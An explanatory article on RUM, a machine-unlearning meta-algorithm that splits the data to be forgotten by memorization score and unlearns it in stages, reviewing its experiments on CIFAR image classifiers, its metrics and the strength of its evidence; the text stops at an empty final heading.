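# RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm of Kairan Zhao and colleagues

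## What machine unlearning is and why some examples are harder to forget

RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm, is a method for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model after training. Earlier methods process all those examples together. RUM splits them into groups by how hard they are to unlearn, chooses an existing unlearning algorithm for each group and decides the order in which to run them. The idea came from experiments on image classifiers, in which some examples were much harder to unlearn than others, and an algorithm that did well on the hard examples did badly on the easy ones.

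RUM comes from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference by Kairan Zhao, George-Octavian Barbulescu and Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick, Meghdad Kurmanji of Cambridge and Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind. Kurmanji, Peter Triantafillou and Eleni Triantafillou had earlier helped devise SCRUB and NegGrad+, two of the algorithms RUM can use.

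### What unlearning is for

The best-known reason to unlearn is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) also list outdated examples, harmful biases and wrong labels as reasons to unlearn. In one test, they swapped the labels of 100 training images, 50 from each of two classes. The resulting model confused the two classes an average of 92 times on the test images over repeated runs, compared with about 18 times for a model trained without the mislabelled images. An attacker can also poison the training data with images that carry a small visual trigger and a false label, so that the trained model misclassifies anything bearing the trigger. Jia, Liu and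 colleagues (2023) used unlearning to weaken such a backdoor in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*.

The examples to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The obvious way to unlearn is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set has no influence on this new model, so researchers use it as the standard of perfect unlearning.

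Retraining is also slow. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-18, a modest image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and timed the removal of a random tenth of the data. Retraining took 43 minutes, while the approximate methods Fine-tune and SalUn took 2.4 and 2.7 minutes. That is bearable for one retraining run, but the time grows with the model and the data, and every new deletion request would require another full run.

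Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so no two retrained models come out identical, and a formal definition has to compare distributions of models. Zhao and colleagues adopt one borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of models from retraining and $\nu$ the distribution from an unlearning algorithm. The algorithm is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearner if, for every measurable set of models $B$,

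$$\mu(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\nu(B) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\mu(B) + \delta.$$

When both constants are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Nobody knows the constants in general for the fast methods that people use on neural networks, so researchers instead compare how the unlearned and retrained models behave.

Kurmanji and colleagues recount two objections to judging unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so reaching the retrained model's weights does not prove that anything was unlearned. Second, retraining with different settings produces a different model, so a method may lose marks for not matching one particular retrained model. The RUM experiments still use the retrained model as their reference, and every score below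 measures distance from it.

### The memorization score

How much there is to unlearn depends on how much the model owes to a given example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a definition. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$ and an example $i$ with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

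The left-hand probability is how often models predict the example's label after training on the whole dataset, and the right-hand one is how often they do so after training on everything except that example.

An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat", has a score close to 0. Models almost always get it right whether or not they trained on it, because they can learn the same thing from thousands of other cat pictures. A cat photograph mislabelled "truck" has a score close to 1. A model with enough capacity will learn to answer "truck" for that picture if it trains on it, but a model trained without it will almost never give that answer. An answer counts as correct here if it matches the label in the dataset, even when the label is wrong.

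Correctly labelled images can also have high scores. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores on real image collections and found a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual pictures at the top of the range. About 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more. Feldman's theory explains why models memorize so much. Many kinds of image are so rare that they appear only once in a training set, and no algorithm can determine from a single example whether it represents a small but real group or is a useless oddity. A model therefore has to memorize both to get the small groups right.

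This definition implies that examples with higher scores should be harder to unlearn. If an example's score is near 0, the original model's output on it is already close to the retrained model's, so the unlearning algorithm has almost nothing to change, whereas a score near 1 means the outputs differ and the algorithm has much more to change. Computing exact scores would take an enormous number of training runs, so in practice researchers estimate them or use a memorization proxy, a quantity that takes less computation and ranks examples in roughly the same order.

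### Five base algorithms

RUM unlearns by applying existing methods, here called base algorithms. The simplest, Fine-tune, continues training the original model on the retain set for a few more passes. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on. L1-sparse, from Jia and colleagues, does the same but adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which shrinks the unimportant ones towards zero. They added the penalty because approximate unlearning comes closer to the result of retraining when a network has fewer active weights.

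NegGrad+ and SCRUB use the forget set directly. NegGrad+ lowers the model's error on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. SCRUB freezes the original model as a "teacher" and trains a copy, the "student", to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues found that pursuing both goals at once made training oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between the two sets and finishes with extra passes on the retain set to repair any damage.

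SalUn assigns each image in the forget set a random wrong label and trains the model to predict these labels, along with the true labels of the retain set. It updates only the "salient" weights, those where a small change most affects the error on the forget set. By default, Fan and colleagues update half of the weights. A simpler related method, Random-label, uses the same relabelling but can update all the weights.

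### Scoring an unlearned model

More forgetting is not always better. A model that does conspicuously badly on an example can give away that somebody had it removed. The target is the retrained model's accuracy, and overshooting it is as much an error as falling short. Zhao and colleagues put this into a single number, the tug-of-war score or ToW:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_{\text{forget}})(1 - \Delta_{\text{retain}})(1 - \Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

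where each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy, as a fraction, on the forget set, the retain set or held-out test images. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match.

SalUn's result on the least memorized CIFAR-10 images shows how ToW is calculated. After unlearning, the model labelled 81.3% of the forget set correctly, against 99.7% for the retrained model, a difference of 0.184. Retain accuracy was nearly 100% for both. Test accuracy was 79.2% against 84.3%, a difference of 0.051. Subtracting each difference from 1 and multiplying the results gives a ToW of about 0.82 × 1.00 × 0.95, or 0.77.

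Accuracy doesn't measure a model's confidence, which a membership inference attack (MIA) can use to infer whether an example was in the training data. For their MIA, Zhao and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish retain-set images from test images by the model's confidence. They then apply it to the forget set and record the fraction it classifies as not in the training data. The MIA gap is the absolute difference between this fraction for the unlearned model and for the retrained model, and lower is better. ToW-MIA is the ToW formula with the MIA gap in place of $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$.

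In the SalUn example, ToW-MIA is only 0.054, against 0.77 for ToW. The attack placed 96% of the forget set outside the training data for the SalUn model but only 1% for the retrained model, an MIA gap of 0.95. The retrained model's figure is low because typical images look like training data to the attack whether or not the model trained on them. SalUn left most of the labels right but disturbed the model's confidence in nearly every image. The attack is fairly simple, and Kurmanji and colleagues had already warned that the simple attacks common in unlearning research are much weaker than those in the privacy literature. It can expose a mismatch like this one, but a small gap doesn't guarantee privacy.

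### Testing difficulty by memorization

To test whether memorized examples are harder to unlearn, Zhao and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by memorization score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: one with the lowest scores, one with scores nearest 0.5, and one with the highest. They ran each algorithm, tuned for its best ToW, on each set and averaged three runs (six for the relabelling methods, which varied more). They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using the larger ResNet-50. "Untouched" in the table is the original model with no unlearning.

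| ToW | CIFAR-10 low | CIFAR-10 medium | CIFAR-10 high | CIFAR-100 low | CIFAR-100 medium | CIFAR-100 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| L1-sparse | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.828 | 0.754 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
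| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |

The untouched model behaves as the definition predicts. On CIFAR-10 it labels every forget-set image correctly at all three levels of memorization, while the retrained model labels 99.7%, 73.6% and 23.4% correctly. On the least memorized CIFAR-10 images, no algorithm scored higher than the untouched model, and Fine-tune and L1-sparse scored slightly lower. On the least memorized CIFAR-100 images, only NegGrad+ scored higher, by 0.003, which is well within the error margins. The untouched model scores very poorly on the most memorized images in both datasets.

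SalUn shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, scoring best on the highly memorized images that are hardest for the other methods. This is because it trains the model on wrong labels. A retrained model would still label an ordinary cat picture correctly, so unlearning that picture should change the prediction almost not at all, but SalUn trains the model to give it a different label. Accuracy on the forget set then drops below the retrained model's, which Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting". On highly memorized images, training on wrong labels has roughly the right effect, because the retrained model also gets most of those labels wrong. SalUn reduced forget accuracy on these images to 32.3%, compared with 45.8% for Fine-tune and a target of 23.4%.

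The evidence for this reversal comes from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's score falls from 0.964 to 0.538 as memorization rises, and the scores of Random-label and the other methods fall too. Even on CIFAR-10, SalUn improves only at the highest level of memorization, since its scores at the low and medium levels are within error of each other. Zhao and colleagues also counted the individual images on which the unlearned and retrained models gave different answers, and by that measure SalUn again did worse as memorization rose (6.0%, 7.5% and 8.0%). The evidence that memorized examples are harder to unlearn is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exception.

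The main argument for mixing algorithms is that no single method is best at all three levels of memorization on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues say that doing nothing is good enough for the low set, Fine-tune is best for the medium set and SalUn is best for the high set. Their own figures, however, put SCRUB above Fine-tune on the medium set, with overlapping error margins. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ is best at all three levels, so there is no reason to switch. A real deletion request would probably contain images from the whole range, so a single algorithm would have to suit both easy and hard examples.

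### Entanglement

Besides memorization, the other difficulty factor in the 2024 paper is entanglement, the degree to which the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal representation of the images. The entanglement score divides the spread within the two sets by the distance of their averages from the overall average. Fine-tune's ToW fell from 0.952 on the least entangled CIFAR-10 forget set to 0.908 on the most entangled, and SalUn's fell from 0.783 to 0.618, probably because forcing a wrong label onto one image also changes the network's output for nearby retained images. The test did not fully isolate entanglement, since average memorization also rose from 0.08 to 0.39 across the same sets. Zhao and colleagues tested RUM only with forget sets split by memorization and left splitting by entanglement to future work.

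## How RUM splits the forget set and unlearns it in stages

RUM is meant for forget sets that mix easy and hard examples. Zhao and colleagues built one from 3,000 CIFAR-10 images: the 1,000 with the lowest memorization scores, the 1,000 with scores nearest 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. The retrained model labels 64.2% of them correctly. Running Fine-tune once on the whole set leaves accuracy too high, at 73.1%, while running SalUn once makes it far too low, at 40.1%.

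The 64.2% is an average over very different groups, since a retrained model gets nearly all the easy images right and most of the hard ones wrong. Good unlearning would change few of the original model's answers on the easy images and most of its answers on the hard ones. RUM unlearns each group in a separate run.

### The procedure

Anyone applying RUM has to decide how to divide the forget set, which base algorithm to use on each subset, and in what order to take the subsets. Write $S$ for the forget set, $R$ for the retain set and $\theta^o$ for the original model. The procedure is then:

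1. Divide $S$ into $K$ subsets with a partition function $\mathcal{F}$, so that every example falls into exactly one subset.
2. Choose a base algorithm for each subset from a pool of existing ones. The paper writes this choice as $\mathcal{M}^{\mathcal{U}}$.
3. Put the subsets in order, a choice written $\mathcal{M}^{\mathcal{O}}$. The result is a list $S'$, in which $S'[i]$ is the subset to unlearn at step $i$.
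4. At each step, run the chosen algorithm $\mathcal{U}_i$ on $S'[i]$, with a retain set $R_i$ made for that step.
5. Return the model that comes out of step $K$.

In symbols, with $\theta^u_i$ for the model after step $i$ and $\theta^u_0 = \theta^o$,

$$\theta^u_i = \mathcal{U}_i(\theta^u_{i-1},\, S'[i],\, R_i), \qquad R_i = R \cup S'[i+1] \cup \dots \cup S'[K].$$

The formula above differs from the printed one only in using $\theta^u_{i-1}$ where Zhao and colleagues write $\theta^o$. Taken literally, their version would start every step from the original model. That doesn't fit the rest of their description, in which they define $\theta^u_i$ as "the unlearned model up to step $i$" and return only the last one. If the last step started from the original model, the output of all the earlier steps would be discarded. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou,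 2024) prints the original model in the formula again, but it too describes the algorithms as running one after another from the first subset to the last. The sensible reading is that each step continues from the model the previous step produced.

The retain set $R_i$ contains the original retain set plus every subset scheduled for a later step. It excludes the subsets that RUM has already processed. Each step is therefore an ordinary unlearning problem, whose ideal result is a model retrained on $R_i$ alone. Images that somebody has asked to delete stay in the training data until RUM reaches their subset, which is odd for a deletion method. If the most memorized images come last, the base algorithms keep training on them, with their original labels, through all the earlier steps.

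None of the three decisions is automatic. In the 2024 experiments, $K$ was 3, the split followed the memorization scores, and Zhao and colleagues picked the algorithms by hand based on their earlier tests on separate levels of memorization. The split was also easier than it would be in practice, because they had built the forget set from the two ends and the middle of the range of scores. In a real request, many scores would fall in between, and someone would have to choose the cut-offs. They also readjusted each algorithm's settings at every step until the accuracy closely matched that of a retrained model. A company using RUM to avoid retraining would have no such model to tune against.

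### Full RUM on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, full RUM leaves the 1,000 least memorized forget-set images alone, applies Fine-tune to the middle 1,000, and then applies SalUn to the 1,000 most memorized. The training set has 45,000 images, so the original retain set has 42,000.

The first step leaves the original model unchanged. In the second, Fine-tune trains it on 43,000 images, the original retain set plus the 1,000 most memorized images, which have not yet been unlearned. The middle 1,000 are left out, and the model is supposed to forget what it learned from them. In the third step, SalUn gives the 1,000 most memorized images random wrong labels and trains the model on them and the 42,000 retained images, which keep their true labels. SalUn did best on CIFAR-10 at this level of memorization.

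The model can still forget about the easy images through disuse, even though RUM does nothing at the first step. These images belong to neither $R_2$ nor $R_3$, so the second and third steps train the model without them. If a request contained only easy images, this forgetting wouldn't happen because there would be no later steps.

Refinement-only RUM (RUM$^{\mathcal{F}}$ in the papers) keeps the split and the sequence but uses the same base algorithm at every step. This separates the effect of splitting from that of switching algorithms. On CIFAR-100 it is the same as full RUM, because NegGrad+ was the best algorithm at every level, so only the CIFAR-10 runs test whether mixing algorithms helps.

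Later work by the same group has mostly used the simpler variant. Zhao and Triantafillou used it throughout their 2024 follow-up. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) describe RUM as three stages (refinement, matching and unlearning), with matching used to pick an algorithm for each subset. In their experiments, though, they apply one base algorithm to all three subsets instead of choosing one for each.

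### Why unlearning in stages helps

Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy on each subset after every step to see how the sequence affects it. The clearest case is refinement-only RUM with SalUn on CIFAR-10, in low-to-high order. The first step pushes accuracy on the easy images too low, as SalUn does whenever it has to unlearn them, and the later steps bring it back up.

The easy images are no longer in any retain set, so the recovery probably comes from training on the thousands of similar images that are. Once SalUn stops forcing wrong labels onto a typical cat picture, ordinary training on other cat pictures restores the right answer, which is also what the retrained model would give. When SalUn runs once on the whole forget set, it keeps forcing wrong labels onto the easy images until the end, and no later training corrects them. Final accuracy on the forget set was 62.9% with staging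 and 40.1% without, against the target of 64.2%.

Staging also lowered accuracy, from 99.8% to 96.5% on the retain set and from 80.4% to 77.9% on the test set. The retrained model scored 100% and 83.9%, respectively.

On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ never lowered accuracy on the easy images, whichever order Zhao and colleagues used. Refinement-only RUM still improved NegGrad+'s score, so repairing excessive forgetting of easy images can't be the only reason staging works. Zhao and colleagues left the rest of the explanation to future work.

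### Does the order matter?

The default order is low to high, but Zhao and colleagues also ran four of the refinement-only versions from high to low. The forget, retain and test columns give accuracy in percent.

| Run | Order | Forget | Retain | Test | ToW | MIA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | | 64.2 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tune | low to high | 69.1 | 99.7 | 83.2 | 0.937 | 0.099 |
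| Fine-tune | high to low | 68.2 | 99.5 | 83.6 | 0.942 | 0.071 |
| SalUn | low to high | 62.9 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 0.887 | 0.031 |
| SalUn | high to low | 74.6 | 99.9 | 82.4 | 0.881 | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | | 52.0 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 1 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | low to high | 50.8 | 98.4 | 68.8 | 0.921 | 0.059 |
| NegGrad+ | high to low | 49.9 | 99.7 | 71.1 | 0.929 | 0.022 |
| L1-sparse | low to high | 52.4 | 97.3 | 64.3 | 0.883 | 0.033 |
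| L1-sparse | high to low | 54.0 | 98.7 | 67.0 | 0.908 | 0.044 |

ToW hardly changes with the order, and the error margins overlap in all four cases. But for SalUn, the two orders get nearly equal scores for different reasons. The low-to-high run matched the retrained model closely on the forget set but lost accuracy on the retain and test images. The high-to-low run kept retain and test accuracy close to the retrained model's but left forget accuracy about ten points too high. ToW multiplies the forget, retain and test terms, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in another.

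The membership inference attack (MIA) does separate the two runs, with a gap for SalUn of 0.031 from low to high memorization and 0.221 from high to low. The surplus in forget accuracy suggests that some of the forgetting may have worn off during the high-to-low run. The retrained model gets nearly every easy image right, so almost all of the surplus must come from the 2,000 medium and highly memorized images, where accuracy was around 16 points above target. SalUn unlearned these images before the easy ones in that run, so training continued for two more rounds after the most memorized images and one more after the medium ones.

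This is a reason to run SalUn on the hardest images last, as full RUM does on CIFAR-10, but it isn't a general rule. With the other three algorithms, the high-to-low order had a slightly higher ToW, and with Fine-tune and NegGrad+ it also had the smaller MIA gap.

### Is doing nothing a form of unlearning?

The great majority of training images have low memorization scores. Under full RUM as tested on CIFAR-10, most images in a typical deletion request would therefore be in the easy subset, which gets no unlearning.

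The standard definition of unlearning supports the choice. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a position paper whose lead author is one of RUM's inventors, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that the definition requires removing only the extra knowledge a model has because it trained on the forget set. Their example is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. After a model perfectly unlearns two circles and a star, it should still recognise the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the others, but it should fail on the star. An easy photograph is like one of the circles, because the model can recognise it from what it learns from other photographs.

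They call this goal, which is also RUM's, "untraining", and they count deletion for privacy as a case of it. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including the parts that the forget set doesn't contain. Doing nothing would fail to achieve unlearning, because the model would still recognise circles.

The limited experiments agree with the definition. On the 3,000 least memorized CIFAR-10 images, no base algorithm had a higher ToW than the untouched model, and the attack's results on the untouched and retrained models differed by only one percentage point. Leaving the easy images alone and then applying SalUn in the next two steps gave a ToW above 0.91, compared with 0.887 for SalUn at all three steps. However, the error margins overlap, and the MIA gap worsened from 0.031 to about 0.1.

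One objection is that the memorization score compares models trained with and without a single image, while a deletion request can remove a thousand together. Suppose a training set contains two near-identical photographs. Each has a score close to 0 because the model can learn the same thing from the other, yet removing both could change the model's answer on either. RUM sorts images by this score, which Triantafillou and colleagues describe as an image's influence on itself. The score leaves out what they call cross-influence, the effect of training on one image on the model's predictions for another.

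In the CIFAR-10 test this made little difference. The model retrained without any of the 3,000 easy images still classified 99.7% of them correctly. But those images came from across the training set, and many similar ones remained. A request to remove every photograph of one person, or every copy of one picture, would be a harder test.

A second objection is that if a company does nothing, it keeps using a model trained on the data of the person who made the request, and outsiders can't tell whether the request needed no action or the company ignored it. Matching accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the formal definition of unlearning compares whole distributions of models, and nobody has measured how far apart those are here. A close match in behaviour may satisfy someone who cares only about what the model reveals, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks deletion means the data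 should have played no part in making the model.

### The privacy onion effect

The remaining objection is that an image that is safe today may not stay safe. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing the images most vulnerable to a membership inference attack makes other, previously safe images more vulnerable. They compared this to peeling off the outer layer of an onion.

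Their attack was much stronger than the one behind the MIA gap. It trains many models on random halves of the data and measures how a model's confidence on each image differs depending on whether that image was in its training half. They first used it on 200,000 models to rank the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by exposure. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed, trained new models on the rest and attacked again.

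At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had at first identified 1.5% of the training images. If the remaining 45,000 had stayed as safe as before, the figure would have dropped to 0.1%, a fifteenfold improvement in privacy, but it dropped only to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as it had been at the start, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Carlini and colleagues also ruled out measurement noise and duplicate images. The effect was local, with a few outliers having masked other images close to them.

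Duplicates can mask each other in the same way as the near-identical photographs. Carlini and colleagues measured this with an attack instead of a memorization score. For the five images whose exposure rose most when they removed duplicates from the dataset, taking out just one or two copies raised the attack's advantage over guessing by an average of 42 percentage points.

RUM computes its scores once, before any unlearning, while all the outliers are still in the data. On CIFAR-10 it takes no action on the easy images and then removes the 1,000 most memorized, the sort whose removal exposes others. Carlini and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning because, if a company skips a deletion when the attack fails on that image, later deletions by other people could make the attack succeed, showing that the image was never properly unlearned.

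The size of the risk for the easiest images is less clear. The effect was strongest in a second layer of outliers, which a split by memorization would probably put in the medium or high subset. But Carlini and colleagues also picked ten images on which the attack had almost no advantage and, for each one, removed the 25 training images that protected it most. The average advantage rose from 0.02 to 0.14, and for some images it reached 0.22. This required deliberately choosing which images to remove, but it could be a real threat if an attacker could file the deletion requests.

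Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent the onion effect either, since Carlini and colleagues observed it in models they had retrained. However well the unlearning works, people whose data stays in the retain set can become more exposed. The MIA gap doesn't measure this because it is computed only on the forget set. If nothing is unlearned, the additional risk falls on the people who asked for their data to be removed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the onion effect may be related to how SalUn's MIA gap varies with the order in which subsets are unlearned, but they didn't test this and left the privacy effects of sequential unlearning to later work.

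A company that wanted to act on every deletion request could run SCRUB on the easy images instead of skipping them. On the least memorized CIFAR-10 images, SCRUB had the same ToW as leaving the model unchanged.

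## What RUM gained in the 2024 experiments, and how strong the evidence is

Zhao and colleagues tested RUM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50. In each case they unlearned 3,000 images from all classes, divided equally between low, medium and high memorization. They repeated each run three times and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals.

Zhao and colleagues ran four base algorithms in three ways. The "vanilla" run unlearns all 3,000 images at once. Refinement-only RUM unlearns the low, medium and high groups one after another with the same algorithm. The "shuffle" run also has three steps of 1,000 images each, but assigns images to them at random.

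The shuffle run is a control. RUM sorts the images by memorization, but it also replaces one unlearning run with three, which usually adds training and always leaves fewer images to forget in each run. If these side effects explained the gains, the shuffle run would produce those gains too.

| ToW | Vanilla | Shuffle | Refinement-only RUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fine-tune | 0.849 ± 0.030 | 0.712 ± 0.040 | 0.937 ± 0.052 |
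| CIFAR-10, L1-sparse | 0.794 ± 0.035 | 0.716 ± 0.023 | 0.900 ± 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ | 0.802 ± 0.028 | 0.632 ± 0.022 | 0.879 ± 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.731 ± 0.070 | 0.727 ± 0.030 | 0.887 ± 0.069 |
| CIFAR-100, Fine-tune | 0.734 ± 0.025 | 0.589 ± 0.036 | 0.784 ± 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, L1-sparse | 0.824 ± 0.011 | 0.604 ± 0.023 | 0.883 ± 0.046 |
| CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ | 0.861 ± 0.069 | 0.613 ± 0.054 | 0.921 ± 0.034 |
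| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 0.545 ± 0.061 | 0.538 ± 0.019 | 0.614 ± 0.037 |

Splitting by memorization raised the average ToW by 0.05 to 0.16 in all eight cases. Shuffle never beat vanilla and was usually much worse, so extra steps alone don't produce the gain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that splitting poorly can make unlearning harder.

A model with no unlearning would score about 0.64 on the CIFAR-10 forget set and 0.51 on the CIFAR-100 forget set, because it labels almost every image correctly. SalUn is therefore barely better than no unlearning on CIFAR-100, with or without RUM.

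### Where the gains came from

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from forget-set accuracy moving closer to the retrained model's 64.2%. For L1-sparse, it fell from 79.3% in the vanilla run to 70.0% with RUM. For NegGrad+, it fell from 76.9% to 61.7%, though retain-set accuracy also fell, from 98.4% to 96.7%.

RUM hurt the model's performance more on CIFAR-100. With RUM, Fine-tune's forget accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.8%, much closer to the target of 52.0%, but its test accuracy also fell, from 70.7% to 63.1%. SalUn's test accuracy fell from 66.3% to 55.6% and its retain accuracy from 94.2% to 79.7%. ToW rose in both cases because it weights a point of forget accuracy about the same as a point of test accuracy. A company that must keep using the model might well prefer the vanilla version.

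The MIA gap also shrank in all eight cases. The largest drop was for SalUn on CIFAR-10, from 0.374 to 0.031. The smallest was for Fine-tune on CIFAR-10, from 0.120 to 0.099. The shuffle run, which split the images randomly, reached 0.098 there, so sorting the images gave Fine-tune no added benefit on this measure.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 runs with ToW-MIA, which replaces forget accuracy with the result of a membership inference attack. RUM raised this score for all four algorithms, and the vanilla and RUM intervals don't overlap for any of them. This is some evidence that the gains don't depend on using accuracy to measure forgetting.

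### What choosing an algorithm for each group added

On CIFAR-10, full RUM (no unlearning, then Fine-tune, then SalUn) reached a ToW of 0.965 ± 0.014, the highest score in the main experiments. On CIFAR-100, full RUM is the same as refinement-only RUM with NegGrad+, which scored 0.921.

Even on CIFAR-10, the gain from mixing algorithms is small and could be chance. Refinement-only RUM with Fine-tune scored 0.937, with an interval that extends to 0.989, and full RUM scored only 0.028 higher.

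Swapping the algorithms is a better test of the choice. Zhao and colleagues ran SalUn on the middle group and Fine-tune on the most memorized images, again leaving the easy images alone. ToW fell to 0.911 ± 0.010, clearly below full RUM. So it matters which algorithm is used on which group, although the swap also changed which algorithm ran last, and later training may undo some of SalUn's forgetting.

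Zhao and colleagues also tested their choice of algorithms on images they had used to make it. They based the choice on earlier tests with the 3,000 least, middling and most memorized images, and the 1,000 images in each RUM group are by construction among those 3,000. They had no separate images for checking whether the choice works on other images.

### SCRUB and the proxy tests

The main RUM experiments don't include SCRUB, even though Zhao and colleagues say they selected from the best-performing algorithms. In their difficulty tests on the middle CIFAR-10 group, SCRUB scored higher than Fine-tune (0.923 against 0.884), and also did so on ToW-MIA (0.913 against 0.842). By their own criterion, SCRUB was at least as good a candidate as Fine-tune for the middle step of full RUM, but they didn't report results for full RUM with SCRUB in that step.

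SCRUB does appear in an appendix test on CIFAR-10 that replaces the memorization score with a proxy. The proxy selects a somewhat different forget set, and the retrained model labels only 50.4% of it correctly.

| ToW, CIFAR-10 with proxy | Vanilla | Shuffle | Refinement-only RUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.731 | 0.829 | 0.927 |
| L1-sparse | 0.754 | 0.618 | 0.907 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.880 | 0.529 | 0.893 |
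| SalUn | 0.859 | 0.638 | 0.737 |
| SCRUB | 0.802 | 0.732 | 0.945 |

SCRUB gained 0.143 from RUM and finished with the best score of the five. This is good evidence that splitting can help an algorithm outside the main experiments.

SalUn did worse with RUM than in its vanilla form, and the intervals for the two don't overlap. With RUM, the model still labelled 75.6% of the forget set correctly, about 25 points too many, and the MIA gap rose from 0.044 to 0.312. Zhao and colleagues say the proxy improves results across algorithms and don't discuss this exception. The exception matters because SalUn had the largest gain in the main experiment and is used for the last step of full RUM.

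Two other results differ from the main experiment. Shuffle beat vanilla for Fine-tune by a margin well outside the error, so a random split isn't always harmful. SalUn's vanilla score was 0.859, compared with 0.731 in the main experiment, on the same dataset and network. Changing the forget set moved that score almost as much as RUM did in the main experiment.

One row of the appendix table is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues print identical accuracies and attack results for Fine-tune and NegGrad+ with RUM. Those values give a ToW of about 0.89, which fits the 0.893 reported for NegGrad+ but not the 0.927 reported for Fine-tune. The Fine-tune values are probably a copying error, and readers can't check the Fine-tune ToW from the published figures.

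The appendix also has proxy tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, using ResNet-18 and an older network, VGG-16. RUM improved ToW in all eight comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.017 for Fine-tune to 0.175 for NegGrad+, both on VGG-16.

### How much could be chance?

The 95% intervals for vanilla and RUM overlap in four of the eight main comparisons: NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, and Fine-tune, NegGrad+ and SalUn on CIFAR-100. Overlap doesn't rule out a difference, particularly because intervals from only three runs are wide, but none of these four gains is well established on its own.

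The comparisons are more convincing taken together. Counting the proxy tests, RUM had the higher average in 20 of 21, which would be very unlikely if splitting the forget set did nothing. But many of the comparisons share a forget set and an original model, so they aren't independent and the odds are hard to state. L1-sparse has the strongest individual results, with intervals that don't overlap in any of the five settings, though the gap is narrow on CIFAR-100.

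The three repeats measure variation from randomness in training but not from the choice of images to forget, because each dataset and ranking had only one forget set. The shift in SalUn's results between the two CIFAR-10 sets suggests that the choice of images has a large effect.

### Tuning against the answer

Zhao and colleagues tuned every step to match the accuracy of a retrained model, and ToW measures that same match. The scores therefore show how well the algorithms can do when a retrained model is available to tune against. In practice, users won't have one, so they should expect lower scores.

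Tuning of this kind is common in unlearning research, and the comparison can still be fair if every method gets it. But researchers have three chances to adjust the settings in a staged run and only one in a vanilla run. The shuffle run would correct for that if it had the same tuning.

The shuffle runs may not have been tuned as carefully as the RUM runs. After the NegGrad+ shuffle run on CIFAR-10, the model still labelled 99.6% of the forget set correctly, so it had forgotten almost nothing. Vanilla NegGrad+ brought that accuracy down to 76.9%, and the last step of a shuffle run is the same kind of problem, because both work on a random mixture of easy and hard images. Careful tuning at each step should have prevented the shuffle result. Zhao and colleagues say they repeated the tuning for all algorithms but don't mention the shuffle runs specifically. If those runs had worse settings,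 the gap between shuffle and RUM overstates the value of sorting by memorization.

The attack results are a partial answer to this, because the tuning aimed at accuracy and the MIA gap shrank anyway.

### A forget set that suits RUM

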